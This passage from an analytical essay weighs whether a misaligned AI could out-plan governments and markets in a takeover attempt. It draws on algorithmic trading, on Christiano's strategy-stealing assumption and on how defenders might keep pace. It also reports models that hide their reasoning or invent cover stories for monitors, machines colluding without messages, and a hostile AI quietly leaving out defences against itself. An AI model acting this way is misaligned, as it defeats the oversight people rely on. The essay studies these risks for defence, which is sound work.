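Even without deception, a fast actor can mistake chance for the effect of its actions. Suppose a shop's daily sales vary randomly by about 10 per cent, and a new price raises them by 2 per cent on average. A manager who compares one day at each price will wrongly conclude that the new price reduced sales about 44 per cent of the time. With 100 days at each price, this falls to about 8 per cent. An AI that thinks faster still has to wait for those days to pass, unless it can test the price in 100 similar shops at once. It can't test a threat on 100 similar governments. Acting faster doesn't always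 help even in a video game. AlphaStar did worse in one test when its developers raised the limit on how quickly it could act.

Haste is most dangerous when a decision could start a war. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers argued for a week before choosing a blockade. If they had been forced to decide on the first day, they might well have chosen an air strike. An AI that left a government only minutes to respond could provoke the violent reaction it most needed to avoid.

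Talbert accepts that machines may have to act without waiting for people in missile defence, where a delay of seconds can be deadly. For deliberate strikes, he wants armed forces to keep some steps slow on purpose, for instance by making officers state in one sentence why a target qualifies. The Decoder reports that the US Navy's 2026 strategy, by contrast, ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning that an AI system's goals don't fully match its users'.

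*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) looks for a compromise in which people set the mission and machines choose how to carry it out at their own speed. This could work well if the system faithfully follows its orders, but if it secretly had other aims, people would lose many of their chances to notice. Armed forces that rush to keep up with one another could therefore make a takeover easier, even if no AI ever out-planned them.

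### Which stages of a contest with states could shrink

Current military uses of AI mostly speed up the early part of Boyd's loop. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) explains that decision-support systems mainly help people observe and orient, by sorting raw intelligence and combining it into one picture. AI also cut battle planning from minutes to seconds in a coalition trial that the Royal Australian Air Force describes. According to a Scale AI report quoted in The Washington Times (2026), American operational plans take two years to write and are often out of date by the time they are printed. Scale AI sells AI to the military, so it has an interest in making the old method look slow.

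| Stage | How far faster thinking could shorten it | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and interpreting information | Very far, if the information is already in digital form | Waiting for new events, or for people to reveal what they intend |
| Planning | Almost completely | Very little |
| Copying data or breaking into computers | Very far | Slow networks, and any halt the defenders impose |
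| Negotiating and winning allies | Partly, since the AI can answer at once | The other side's meetings, and the growth of trust |
| Changing laws or winning court cases | Hardly at all | Notice periods, hearings and votes |
| Moving or building things | Partly, through better design and scheduling | Transport, construction and testing |
| Making people obey after a takeover | Hardly at all | Finding and overcoming resistance in many places |

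Ammunition supply is a mixed case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used it to show how AI could improve military staff work. Software might decide within seconds which artillery unit needs shells most, but a lorry still has to deliver them.

Speed would help an AI most in a takeover that relied mainly on computers, so the AI would have good reason to do as much as it could through them. Speed would help much less in politics, where the AI would have to wait for the people whose reactions are hardest to predict. Correcting mistakes quickly would therefore be least able to replace foresight in politics, where the AI would most need a substitute, unless it could finish before anyone reacted.

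### Measuring real response times

Hardly anyone knows how quickly institutions could stop a misbehaving AI. The Navy's strategy includes a measure called "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response. Regulators, banks and cloud-computing companies could time themselves in a similar way with unannounced drills. The organisers would plant signs that an AI system was out of control, then record when staff noticed, when somebody with authority decided to act and when the system stopped. The average time across institutions would be a poor guide, because an AI would have to act faster than the fastest institution able to stop it.

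Researchers also need to know how much of an AI's own cycle is spent waiting. They could roughly estimate this from logs of AI agents doing long commercial projects that involve suppliers, customers and officials. Thinking 1,000 times faster makes a cycle about 3 times faster if 30 per cent of it is waiting, 20 times faster if 5 per cent is, and 91 times faster if 1 per cent is. If waiting took up more than 30 per cent of most steps towards real power, speed alone would seldom let an AI make many moves for each one a government made.

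A crisis exercise could test whether speed makes up for poor foresight. One AI would forecast well but move only as often as a team of experienced officials. Another would forecast badly but get ten moves for each of theirs. In half the games, the second AI would see early signs of the officials' reaction after every move, and in the other half it would see nothing until they replied. If it won only when it could see the early signs, it would be winning by correcting its mistakes, and officials could protect themselves by hiding their reactions. If it won just as often without them, it would be winning by finishing first, and a quick way to halt or reverse its moves would be the better defence.

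## What algorithmic trading shows about machine strategy

Financial markets are a closer match than board games to a struggle in which the opponents learn. Machines have competed in them for decades against skilled people and one another, with real money at stake. Anyone with capital can enter, so a program that beats today's traders may face better ones next year. A trading strategy also tends to stop working once enough people copy it, whereas a method for winning a chess endgame works no matter how many players know it.

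### Why trading advantages fade

The efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in its best-known form in 1970, holds that prices already reflect the available information. If traders learned that a share priced at 100 would be worth 110 next week, they would buy it until it cost nearly 110, and latecomers would gain almost nothing. On this view, nobody can reliably beat the market without taking more risk. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that this can't be entirely true, because if research never paid, nobody would do the research that keeps prices accurate.

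In 2004, the MIT economist Andrew Lo proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis, which compares a market to an ecosystem in which traders rely on rules of thumb. A profitable rule attracts money and imitators until the profit shrinks, and then a change in conditions creates new opportunities. If Lo is right, a superhuman trader would need to keep finding new rules to stay profitable.

McLean and Pontiff measured how quickly such profits shrink in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They took 97 characteristics academic studies had linked to later share returns, such as a recent rise in price. For most of these, they calculated the profit from buying the fifth of shares the study favoured most and betting against the fifth it favoured least. The average profit was 0.58 per cent a month over the years each study covered. It was 26 per cent lower between the end of the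 study's data and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication.

The first drop is an upper limit on how much of the original profit was luck, which researchers can mistake for a pattern when they test many candidates. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the research and traded on it. But about two-fifths of the profit survived over an average of 13 years after publication. More of it survived among shares that were risky or expensive to trade, so opponents may leave a known weakness open if closing it is too risky or expensive.

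Copying also creates a danger that traders with similar strategies will lose money together. After publication, the portfolios that McLean and Pontiff studied began to move more closely with others based on published research. In August 2007, several computer-driven funds lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Lo later argued that one fund had probably sold its shares in a hurry, which hurt the others because they held similar shares. Copies of a single AI model could fail together in the same way.

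Advantages in speed are just as hard to keep. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) studied London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders, which let them see who won and who lost each race to trade. There was about one race a minute for each of Britain's hundred largest listed companies, and the most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the smallest step a price can move, but the researchers estimated that such races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. A firm that becomes slightly faster can profit from these races only until a rival catches up.

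### The Medallion fund

One fund, Medallion, has stayed far ahead anyway. Its programs trade on patterns in market data, and it belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a company that the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons founded in 1982. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that the fund returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. CXO Advisory gives the average after fees as 39 per cent. Fortune (2024) reports that Medallion kept beating the market even as computing became cheaper and competitors tried to build similar programs.

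The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 compounding at Medallion's returns before fees would have grown to almost $400 million, compared with $1,910 in the American stock market. He also calculated that an investor who knew every month whether shares would beat government bills, and always held the better of the two, would have ended with $331,288. Medallion earned far more than this investor would have by having a slight advantage on a huge number of less important predictions.

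The advantage on each trade was apparently very slight. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75 per cent of its trades. Suppose every trade wins or loses the same amount and the results are independent. After n trades, the fund's wins exceed its losses by 0.015n on average, with a standard deviation of about √n. After 10,000 trades, the average lead is 150 and the standard deviation is 100, so the fund is ahead about 93 per cent of the time. After a million trades, the average lead is 15 standard deviations, and an overall loss is practically impossible.

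Medallion's skill wins a single trade 50.75 per cent of the time. An advantage that small would hardly help in an all-or-nothing bid for power, but it could help an AI that was still gathering resources in small steps.

### Why Medallion did not grow to control the market

After 28 years, a fund that started with $10 billion and grew by 39 per cent a year would reach $100 trillion, roughly the value of the world's listed shares. Medallion instead closed to outside investors in 1993 and paid out its profits. Whyte reports that its assets stayed at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, although it earned more than 29 per cent after fees every year.

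The likely reason is that large trades earn less per dollar. A fund that buys a lot of an underpriced share pushes the price up and has to pay more for the rest. Suppose a strategy would return 60 per cent a year on a small sum, and each billion dollars invested in it lowers the return on the whole sum by 3 percentage points. With $10 billion the return is 30 per cent, and the profit is $3 billion. With $15 billion the return falls to 15 per cent, and the profit is $2.25 billion. With $20 billion there is no profit. These numbers are invented, but they show why owners who wanted the most profit might refuse to let the fund grow.

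Renaissance's other funds accept outside money and follow different strategies. In 2018 two of them gained 8.5 and 3.2 per cent, while Medallion gained 76 per cent. The gap was narrower in 2016, when, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020), the other two gained 21.5 and 10.7 per cent and Medallion gained 25 per cent after its higher fees. Still, the company has had fairly ordinary results whenever it has left Medallion's niche of holding investments for a week or two at most. That fits Barak and Edelman's claim that skill counts for less over longer periods, but the other funds are also bigger, and either difference could explain their results.

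The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* puts the Medallion fund's trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion, most of which went to employees. The American federal government now spends that much in about five days. Some of the money bought political influence, but Simons became a major donor to the Democrats and Mercer to the Republicans, so the fund's success did not push politics in one direction.

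### Collusion without instructions

Competitors don't always reduce each other's profits. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program kept a running estimate of how profitable every price would be in the long run, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages, but they learned to charge high prices, typically earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

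The programs kept prices high by punishing each other's price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Suppose each seller earns 10 a round when both charge the high price and 6 when both charge the low one, while a seller who undercuts the other earns 14 in that round. If two rounds of low prices follow, undercutting earns 14 + 6 + 6 = 26 over three rounds, while keeping the high price earns 30.

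Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found similar behaviour in a simulated financial market, where learning programs traded less aggressively than competition would normally require. The threat of retaliation deterred some programs. Others lost money on a few aggressive trades through bad luck, so they stopped making such trades and never learned that they were usually profitable.

This matters for takeover because Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of copies depends on AI systems acting together. The pricing experiments show that machines can collude without leaving messages for people to find. But Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds with the same partner to do so. When Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn (2022) paired programs of this kind with partners they had not trained with, the collusion broke down. Language models might do better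 with unfamiliar partners, since they can reason about what another model is likely to do, and in the simulated vending business some agreed on prices by email.

### Language models trading real money

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, lets general-purpose models trade real money without human help. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which began in October 2025. Six models started with $10,000 each to bet on the prices of six cryptocurrencies. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices and the state of its account, but no news. It could bet on a rise or a fall, and borrow to make bets much larger than its account.

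Over the 17-day season, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22 per cent and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5 per cent. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the other four models lost between 31 and 63 per cent. GPT-5 lost the most, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also puts its loss at 63 per cent. The balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* imply that the four lost between 42 and 59 per cent. On either account, the six models together lost nearly 30 per cent of their money.

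A second contest, "season 1.5", began that November, with eight models betting on American technology shares. Each model played under four sets of conditions, including one that required caution and one that showed it how its rivals were doing. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money overall. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35 per cent in the version that showed rivals' results. It made 158 trades in that version, while Qwen made 1,418. Qwen had won the first season with only 43 trades, so the restraint that may have helped it then did not carry over. By late November 2026, Nof1 had not started the full second season, in which it plans to let models search the web and think for longer.

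Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that models are good at research but poor at weighing the many factors that move a share price. They also trade too often, and every trade costs money.

### Why a few weeks of returns prove little

Nof1 warns that its samples are small and its contests short, and one trade it describes shows how much that matters. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was up 2.6 per cent when it placed a bet on bitcoin worth about $67,000, more than six times the value of its account. Less than 16 hours later, bitcoin had risen by under 3 per cent and Claude was up 23 per cent, helped by its other bets. Claude would have looked like a skilled trader if the contest had ended on 20 October, but it finished the season with a loss of at least 31 per cent.

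We can estimate how often a model with no skill would do as well as the winner. Suppose it keeps bets worth three times its account in coins whose annual returns have a standard deviation of 60 per cent. Its returns would have a standard deviation of 180 per cent a year, or about 39 per cent over 17 days. Ignoring fees, it would match or beat the winner's 22 per cent gain about 28 per cent of the time. If six such models traded independently, at least one would do this well about 86 per cent of the time.

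Telling skill from luck takes longer when returns vary more. If a trader beats the market by μ a year on average, with a standard deviation of σ, its lead reaches two standard deviations after

T = (2σ/μ)² years.

A fund that beats the market by 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10, would need 16 years of results to distinguish its skill from luck at two standard errors. Medallion, with an average return of 66 per cent and a standard deviation of 32, would need about 11 months. By the same rough measure, even Medallion would lose money in about one in three 17-day contests.

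The losses in Alpha Arena are slightly more informative than the gains, because fees reliably reduce the returns of a model that trades too much. ThinkAdvisor also mentions a count of 11 such contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the typical model did so in only two. Even so, these contests would probably miss a model that was good at trading. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk expects anyone who finds a profitable AI strategy to keep quiet about it.

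### Betting through a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested models over a longer run of decisions. Each model bet on football matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using real bookmakers' odds. It had decades of past results and player statistics, could write its own prediction software, and received new results after each of about 120 match days. It had to place at least one bet every match day, but could bet as little as a penny.

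The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. If a bet pays r for every 1 staked and wins with probability p, the share of one's money that gives the fastest long-run growth is

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

The hard part is knowing p. Suppose the odds are even, so r is 1, and a model estimates that its team has a 55 per cent chance. Under the rule, it stakes 10 per cent of its money. If the estimate is right, 120 such bets will typically increase its money by 82 per cent, but if the true chance is 50 per cent, they will typically reduce it by 45 per cent. A bettor's estimates must therefore be closer to the truth than the odds are, by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. In KellyBench that margin was 5.3 per cent, so on an evenly matched bet a model had to be right almost 53 per cent of the time to break even, and Medallion's rate of 50.75 per cent would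 have lost money.

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money. All five models estimated probabilities less accurately than the market on the bets they placed, but many of their mistakes had little to do with football. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version of the Kelly formula, never managed to use it, and accidentally staked 98 per cent of its remaining money on one match. In eight runs, a model declared the season over before it had ended.

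The models were also poor at applying what they had noticed. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so there was almost nothing to base a prediction on. One run of GLM-5 recognised this on the first day and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting freely on the two other newly promoted teams. Runs that kept updating their methods lost 11 per cent on average, while those that never did lost 70 per cent. Stronger models may update more, so we can't credit the whole difference to updating. One run of GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the odds, so it bet pennies for the rest of the season, which was perhaps the best strategic decision in the experiment.

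Newer models have replaced all five and may well do better, since AI forecasters are now roughly as accurate as professional human ones. But matching the best forecasters wouldn't guarantee a profit, because the odds already reflect the opinions of many good forecasters.

### From markets to governments

Markets give machines plentiful data, clear scores and millions of chances to practise. After decades of these advantages, the fund run by the most successful known trading operation stays at about $10 billion. If a small strategic advantage naturally grew into control, we should have seen it happen in markets. An AI that hoped to turn a slight edge over people into ever greater power would face the same two obstacles, since its opponents would learn from its successes and its larger moves would change the situation it was trying to exploit.

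But markets may be unusually hard to beat. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by correcting the mistake, so large mistakes seldom last. Hardly anyone profits from correcting a government's mistakes, and governments can persist with a bad policy for years. A strategist might therefore find far more mistakes to exploit in politics than in share prices. The models' failure to beat the football odds is weak evidence that they would fail to outwit an official.

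Enforced rules both protected and restricted Medallion, which makes the comparison with an AI takeover less certain. Exchanges make sure that winners get paid, and Medallion's rivals could not confiscate its profits or shut it down for winning. Renaissance has also used the courts to protect its secrets. An AI caught trying to take over would lose these protections. But Medallion could not legally break into a competitor's computers or blackmail a regulator, and an AI that ignored the law could try both.

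Quick feedback matters at least as much. A trader with a failing strategy can see the losses within days, but an AI might spend a year cultivating an official without realizing that the official had distrusted it from the start. We can therefore learn most from trading about the stage in which an AI earns money openly, under rules that others enforce, and very little about what would happen once it broke those rules.

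### What trading record would count

A long run of profits would not be enough to show general strategic competence, because a trader could earn them from one trick that nobody else had found. The Medallion fund's record is long enough to rule out luck, but its methods are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often it has had to replace them.

A more informative record would come from an AI that traded in many unrelated markets, including new ones with no price history. The organisers would publish its trades after a short delay so that rivals could copy them. A second copy would keep using the strategies that the first had at the start. If only the second copy's profits faded, the first would be finding new strategies as fast as its opponents learned the old ones. If both stayed profitable, the original strategies were probably just hard to copy.

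Using many markets would also reduce the role of luck. A trader whose average yearly gain equals the standard deviation of its yearly gains needs four years in one market to get two standard deviations ahead, but only three months across 16 unrelated markets. The contest should still last several years, because rivals need time to respond. The organisers would have to commit to publishing every run, including the failures.

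Even this would not test persuasion or alliance-building, which ordinary trading hardly requires. Some investors need both, such as those who buy a stake in a badly run company and try to replace its board, or who negotiate with a bankrupt firm's other creditors. They have to win over people who can refuse, and their opponents hire lawyers and change the terms. If an AI repeatedly outperformed experienced investors with the same money in such contests, that would be much stronger evidence that it could out-plan an institution than any number of small trades. This evidence would also take far longer to collect, since each contest can last a year and a convincing record would need many of them.

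## Whether defenders with AI of their own could keep pace

An AI that tried to take over would face governments, armies and companies that were using AI too, just as a successful trader's rivals can buy similar computers and hire similar mathematicians. How good its strategy would have to be therefore depends on how capable its opponents are. Even a mediocre planner might win if its opponents had fallen far enough behind, and a system that could have outwitted every institution of 2020 might lose to those of 2030.

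### Barak and Edelman's second hypothesis

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They give two conditions for humans losing control, and the second is relevant here. It is the hypothesis that only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful in several key domains.

If this second hypothesis is false, a hostile AI would have to beat people whose tools were about as powerful as it was and had no long-term plans. Those tools could monitor other AIs and help programmers prove that important software is secure. If the hypothesis is true, defenders would have to choose between weaker tools and tools that might have reasons to change sides. The essay's optimism about human defenders therefore depends on the hypothesis being false.

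They doubt it mainly because they think skill counts for less over long horizons. They also think engineers may be able to extract short-term tools from long-term systems, much as ideas from AlphaZero helped improve the chess program Stockfish. And they point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists a very long time to discover.

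The point about checking works well for proofs and software, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay's own claim that nobody can judge a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Defenders could fairly safely accept a security fix from an AI they didn't trust if they could test it, but they would have no such test for the AI's advice on whether to confront a rival government.

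### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) offers a different reason to think defenders could keep up. The name comes from an argument in game theory and doesn't refer to spying. In the board game Hex, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that method, since an extra piece never hurts.

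Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applies the idea to AIs whose goals conflict with ours. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with comparable resources could use a similar one to gain about as much "flexible influence". By this he means influence that people can use later, once they have decided what they want.

Suppose a hostile AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and an equally good strategy. By symmetry, all 100 players can expect the same share, so humans keep 99 per cent on average. This holds however clever the AI is, provided that people's own AI is equally clever. But because this is only an average, the AI could still have a 1 per cent chance of ending up with everything.

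The symmetry protects whoever has the most resources, so it would also help hostile AIs that already held most of the world's resources. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that he mainly worries about people deploying AIs without having solved alignment, and those AIs then acquiring most of them. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the fact that humanity now has all the power, so humanity would first have to give some up by mistake.

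### How the assumption could fail

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be that people might learn to build very capable AI without learning to make it pursue their goals. Building a smarter AI would then be a good strategy for the AI but wouldn't help people. Barak and Edelman would answer that people could rely on short-term tools, which again requires their second hypothesis to be false.

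A hostile AI might also have better information. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, suggested in the comments that it could follow a plan people's own AI couldn't observe or understand. Christiano replied that defenders wouldn't need to see the plan, because their AI could use whatever procedure had found it. Dai answered that someone playing chess against a superhuman program may see it taking better positions but be unable to do anything about it except let another program choose every move. Christiano's reply therefore works only if people accept strategies they can't understand, as the owners of Barak and Edelman's imaginary AI-run company would have to. Using an equally good procedure also wouldn't give defenders information that only the hostile AI had, such as which bank accounts it controlled.

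Fewer scruples could help the AI too. A group with 1 per cent of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of all resources, and a majority that values the world can't make the same threat. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive AI has to obey the law while an attacker doesn't, and that an attacker's victory in one field could undo the defences in all the others. Christiano replies that a majority can stop a minority without copying its tactics. The law helps the majority do this, because courts and police can freeze accounts and seize computers. His reply works well for fraud or hacking by a weak AI, but poorly for a credible threat of catastrophe.

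Some goals are also easier to pursue than human ones. Developers can train an AI to raise a measurable number much more easily than they can train it to make people's lives go well, and AIs with simple goals might find it easier to agree on a compromise. Christiano's idea of flexible influence deals with part of this problem, because people can tell their AI to protect their money and keep them in control without first agreeing on an ideal future. They could divide the proceeds later by voting, or even by lottery. But "keep us in control" is still harder to measure than a bank balance, and an AI could satisfy a poor definition of it while people lost their real influence.

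Three other items on Christiano's list matter for a contest with governments.

| Advantage for a hostile AI | Reply | How well the reply holds |
|---|---|---|
| It can invest everything, while people also spend on their own lives | The advantage comes only once, and a majority could tax savers | Fairly well, if people notice in time |
| It can threaten people's health or environment | Machines also depend on fragile infrastructure | Poorly, if the AI has secure backups |
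| It can change what people want by persuading them | People can limit contact with sources they don't trust | Poorly for politicians, who have to talk to strangers |

The first advantage could be substantial. If humans held 99 per cent of the resources and invested a tenth of them, an AI that held the other 1 per cent and invested all of it would account for about 9 per cent of all investment.

### What happened to advanced chess

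In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match of what he called "advanced chess", in which both players could consult computers. In tournaments from 2005 to 2008, people and programs could team up however they liked, and the teams did better than the best humans or the best machines alone. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first of these tournaments, beating grandmasters who also had machines. The amateurs were weaker players but better at deciding which program to trust in which position.

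That skill lost its value as the programs improved. Barak and Edelman note that there seems to have been no major advanced chess tournament since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human on each team would be superfluous. Correspondence players are still allowed to use programs and have days to consider each move. According to a commenter in *ELO rating*, a forum thread on the chess site Lichess, the world championship that began in 2022 had 126 draws and no wins. A lower-level event had one win in 137 games, after a blunder that wasn't among the program's top five suggestions, so human input may have caused the event's only loss.

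People may still be useful partners to AI in politics, as they were in chess in 2005. The Civilization agent missed a cultural threat for about 100 turns, so a person watching for such threats could have been valuable. If AI gets better at noticing when a plan is failing, people will have less to contribute in politics too.

Unlike chess players, whose goal is fixed, governments constantly have to choose how much money, freedom or safety to give up for something else, and no program can settle this by calculation. People would therefore still have to make these choices after AI had surpassed them at choosing the means. But their involvement wouldn't help defenders win, because every pause to consult a minister would cause a delay that a fully automated opponent doesn't face. Defenders could reduce these delays by having people set broad aims and limits in advance, but those people would then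 understand less of what their AI was doing.

Stockfish was clearly weaker than AlphaZero but still drew 72 of their 100 chess games. That is more encouraging for defenders, who only have to avoid losing. If they held out as often against a stronger AI, its first attempt would fail 72 per cent of the time. But if it could try five times without penalty, they would survive all five attempts only 19 per cent of the time. So defenders with slightly weaker AI need to catch and stop an attacker after its first failure.

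### Unequal access to the best models

Defenders can match an attacker's strategy only if they have comparable AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. She also writes that unreleased models were responsible for the breach of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face was defending itself against AI it couldn't have bought.

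Staff at the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would keep the models from criminals, but also from banks, power companies and governments that need to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Giving selected defenders early access might be a reasonable compromise.

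Being one generation behind can matter a great deal. A company that had tested a network like Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that it was secure, even though two newer models could reliably break in.

Whether a lead grows depends on how AI improves. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. As a rough illustration, if capability doubles every six months, a leader 18 months ahead of a ministry is always 2³, or 8, times as capable. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same 18-month lead makes it 2⁶, or 64, times as capable.

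Buterin and Daniel Kokotajlo have argued about how far behind defenders could fall and still survive. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), Buterin objects that the scenario's leading AI gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to improve the defences of buildings. Even a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

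Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI could block any particular attack but thought a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, replied that building physical infrastructure takes years anyway, so six months shouldn't be decisive. Both could be right, because a six-month lead could decide an attack on computers but matter much less in one that required new factories.

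### Slow adoption by governments

Governments can also fall behind by failing to use AI that anyone can buy. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up 69 per cent in a year. Of the uses whose stage of development was known, nearly 60 per cent were still pilots or not yet in operation. Agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year starts. AI models took less than half that time to go from occasionally beating a weakly defended test network to reliably beating Zero Energy.

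These counts come from the agencies themselves and leave out whatever they can't disclose. Adoption is also uneven. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) reports that the Department of Defense accounts for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. The armed forces may therefore be better prepared for an open attack than civilian regulators are for an AI that gains influence through contracts and lobbying. Vaintrob also warns that agencies that wait too long may adopt AI hastily in a crisis, with little time for testing. An AI seeking access to government systems might find it easier to get in those conditions.

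Slow adoption complicates the exchange about moving thresholds under *Not all capabilities will be created equal*. The post's author doubted that better tools would keep people ahead, because AIs could steal strategies from humans. Gooen expected strategic agents to have only a limited advantage at first, because people would be using other AI systems. Both could be right at different times, but a new tool raises the threshold only once people start using it, and a ministry may need two years to adopt a program that an AI agent can adopt in minutes.

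### Whether defenders could trust their advisers

AI developers have the best models, so they should be the best-equipped defenders, unless one of those models is the threat. The developer would then be asking for help from the model it suspects. An older model may be easier to trust, but it is also easier to outwit. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

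An AI adviser could do serious damage without lying. Kokotajlo imagines a hostile AI that enthusiastically develops all sorts of defences except the ones that would stop it. Davidson proposed that the company check for this by asking both its AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that staff would ever agree on what such an omission meant, since an honest adviser could also have different priorities. The check is still worth doing because it takes little effort, but it can't reveal a defence that the experts have missed too.

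Asking several advisers helps only if they fail independently. If three advisers each have a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a dangerous flaw, and their errors are independent, all three will overlook it in one case in 1,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot or hidden aim, all three could overlook it in one case in ten. Models from different developers should be safer, but the researcher Abram Demski pointed out in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post that even thousands of companies would be using similar methods and data.

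Buterin would give people AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. He argues that someone facing a brilliant persuader could cope with help from a slightly less brilliant analyst. Kokotajlo replies that in the version of *AI 2027* that ends in catastrophe, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Buterin concedes that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. His proposal seems promising if AI can be made loyal and the gap between actors is small, but defenders can't take either for granted.

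### Signs that defenders are keeping up or falling behind

| What to observe | Defenders keeping up | Defenders falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a model's first internal use and defenders' access to it | Shrinking to weeks | Growing, or no access at all |
| Who discovers an AI's break-in | The victim, within hours | The AI's developer, much later |
| AI projects in government | Most pilots lead to working systems within a year | Agencies finish pilots after the model is obsolete |
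| Advice from different developers' models | One model catches flaws that researchers planted in another's advice | All the models miss the same flaws |

A more direct test would have the newest model attack a simulated company or government while human teams defended the target with AI that was equally new, three months older or a year older. If teams with year-old models held out almost as often as teams with the newest, unequal access would matter much less than Kokotajlo fears. If three months made a large difference, defenders would need access to a new model before its developer used it widely in-house.

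Researchers could add a version of advanced chess to the same exercise. In some teams, people would approve every decision. In others, they would set only the aims and limits, and in the rest AI would do everything. If the fully automated teams won easily, Barak and Edelman's second hypothesis would look more plausible, and defenders would have to trust their AI to make decisions as well as give advice. If the teams that set only aims and limits did just as well, people could keep control of the aims without losing the contest.
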